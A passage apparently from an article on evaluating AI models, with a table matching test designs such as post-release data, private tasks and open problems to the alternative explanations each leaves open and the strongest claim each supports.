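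Mathematics also has the advantage that a computer can check each step, so a system can discard its mistakes and try again. A model diagnosing disease from an unfamiliar scanner's images gets no such feedback. Each open problem works as a test only once, because the published proof can enter the next model's training data.

### Matching the design to the claim

The claims in the table assume that the release dates are correct, the records of the training data are accurate and the held-out data did not leak.

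| Design | What could still explain a good result | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Data recorded after the model's release | Training on the same domain | The model can handle new examples from this domain |
| Domain absent from disclosed training data | Training on related domains | The model can handle this domain without having trained on it |
| New items generated from a common rule | Training on the same rule | The model can apply a familiar rule to new items |
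| Distortion that is rare on the web | Some exposure to the distortion, or to similar ones | The model tolerates this distortion after little or no practice with it |
| Private tasks of a known type | Practice on similar tasks | The model can work out new tasks of this type |
| Open problem with a checked solution | Study of the field, help from people, many failed attempts | The system found at least one correct answer that nobody had known |
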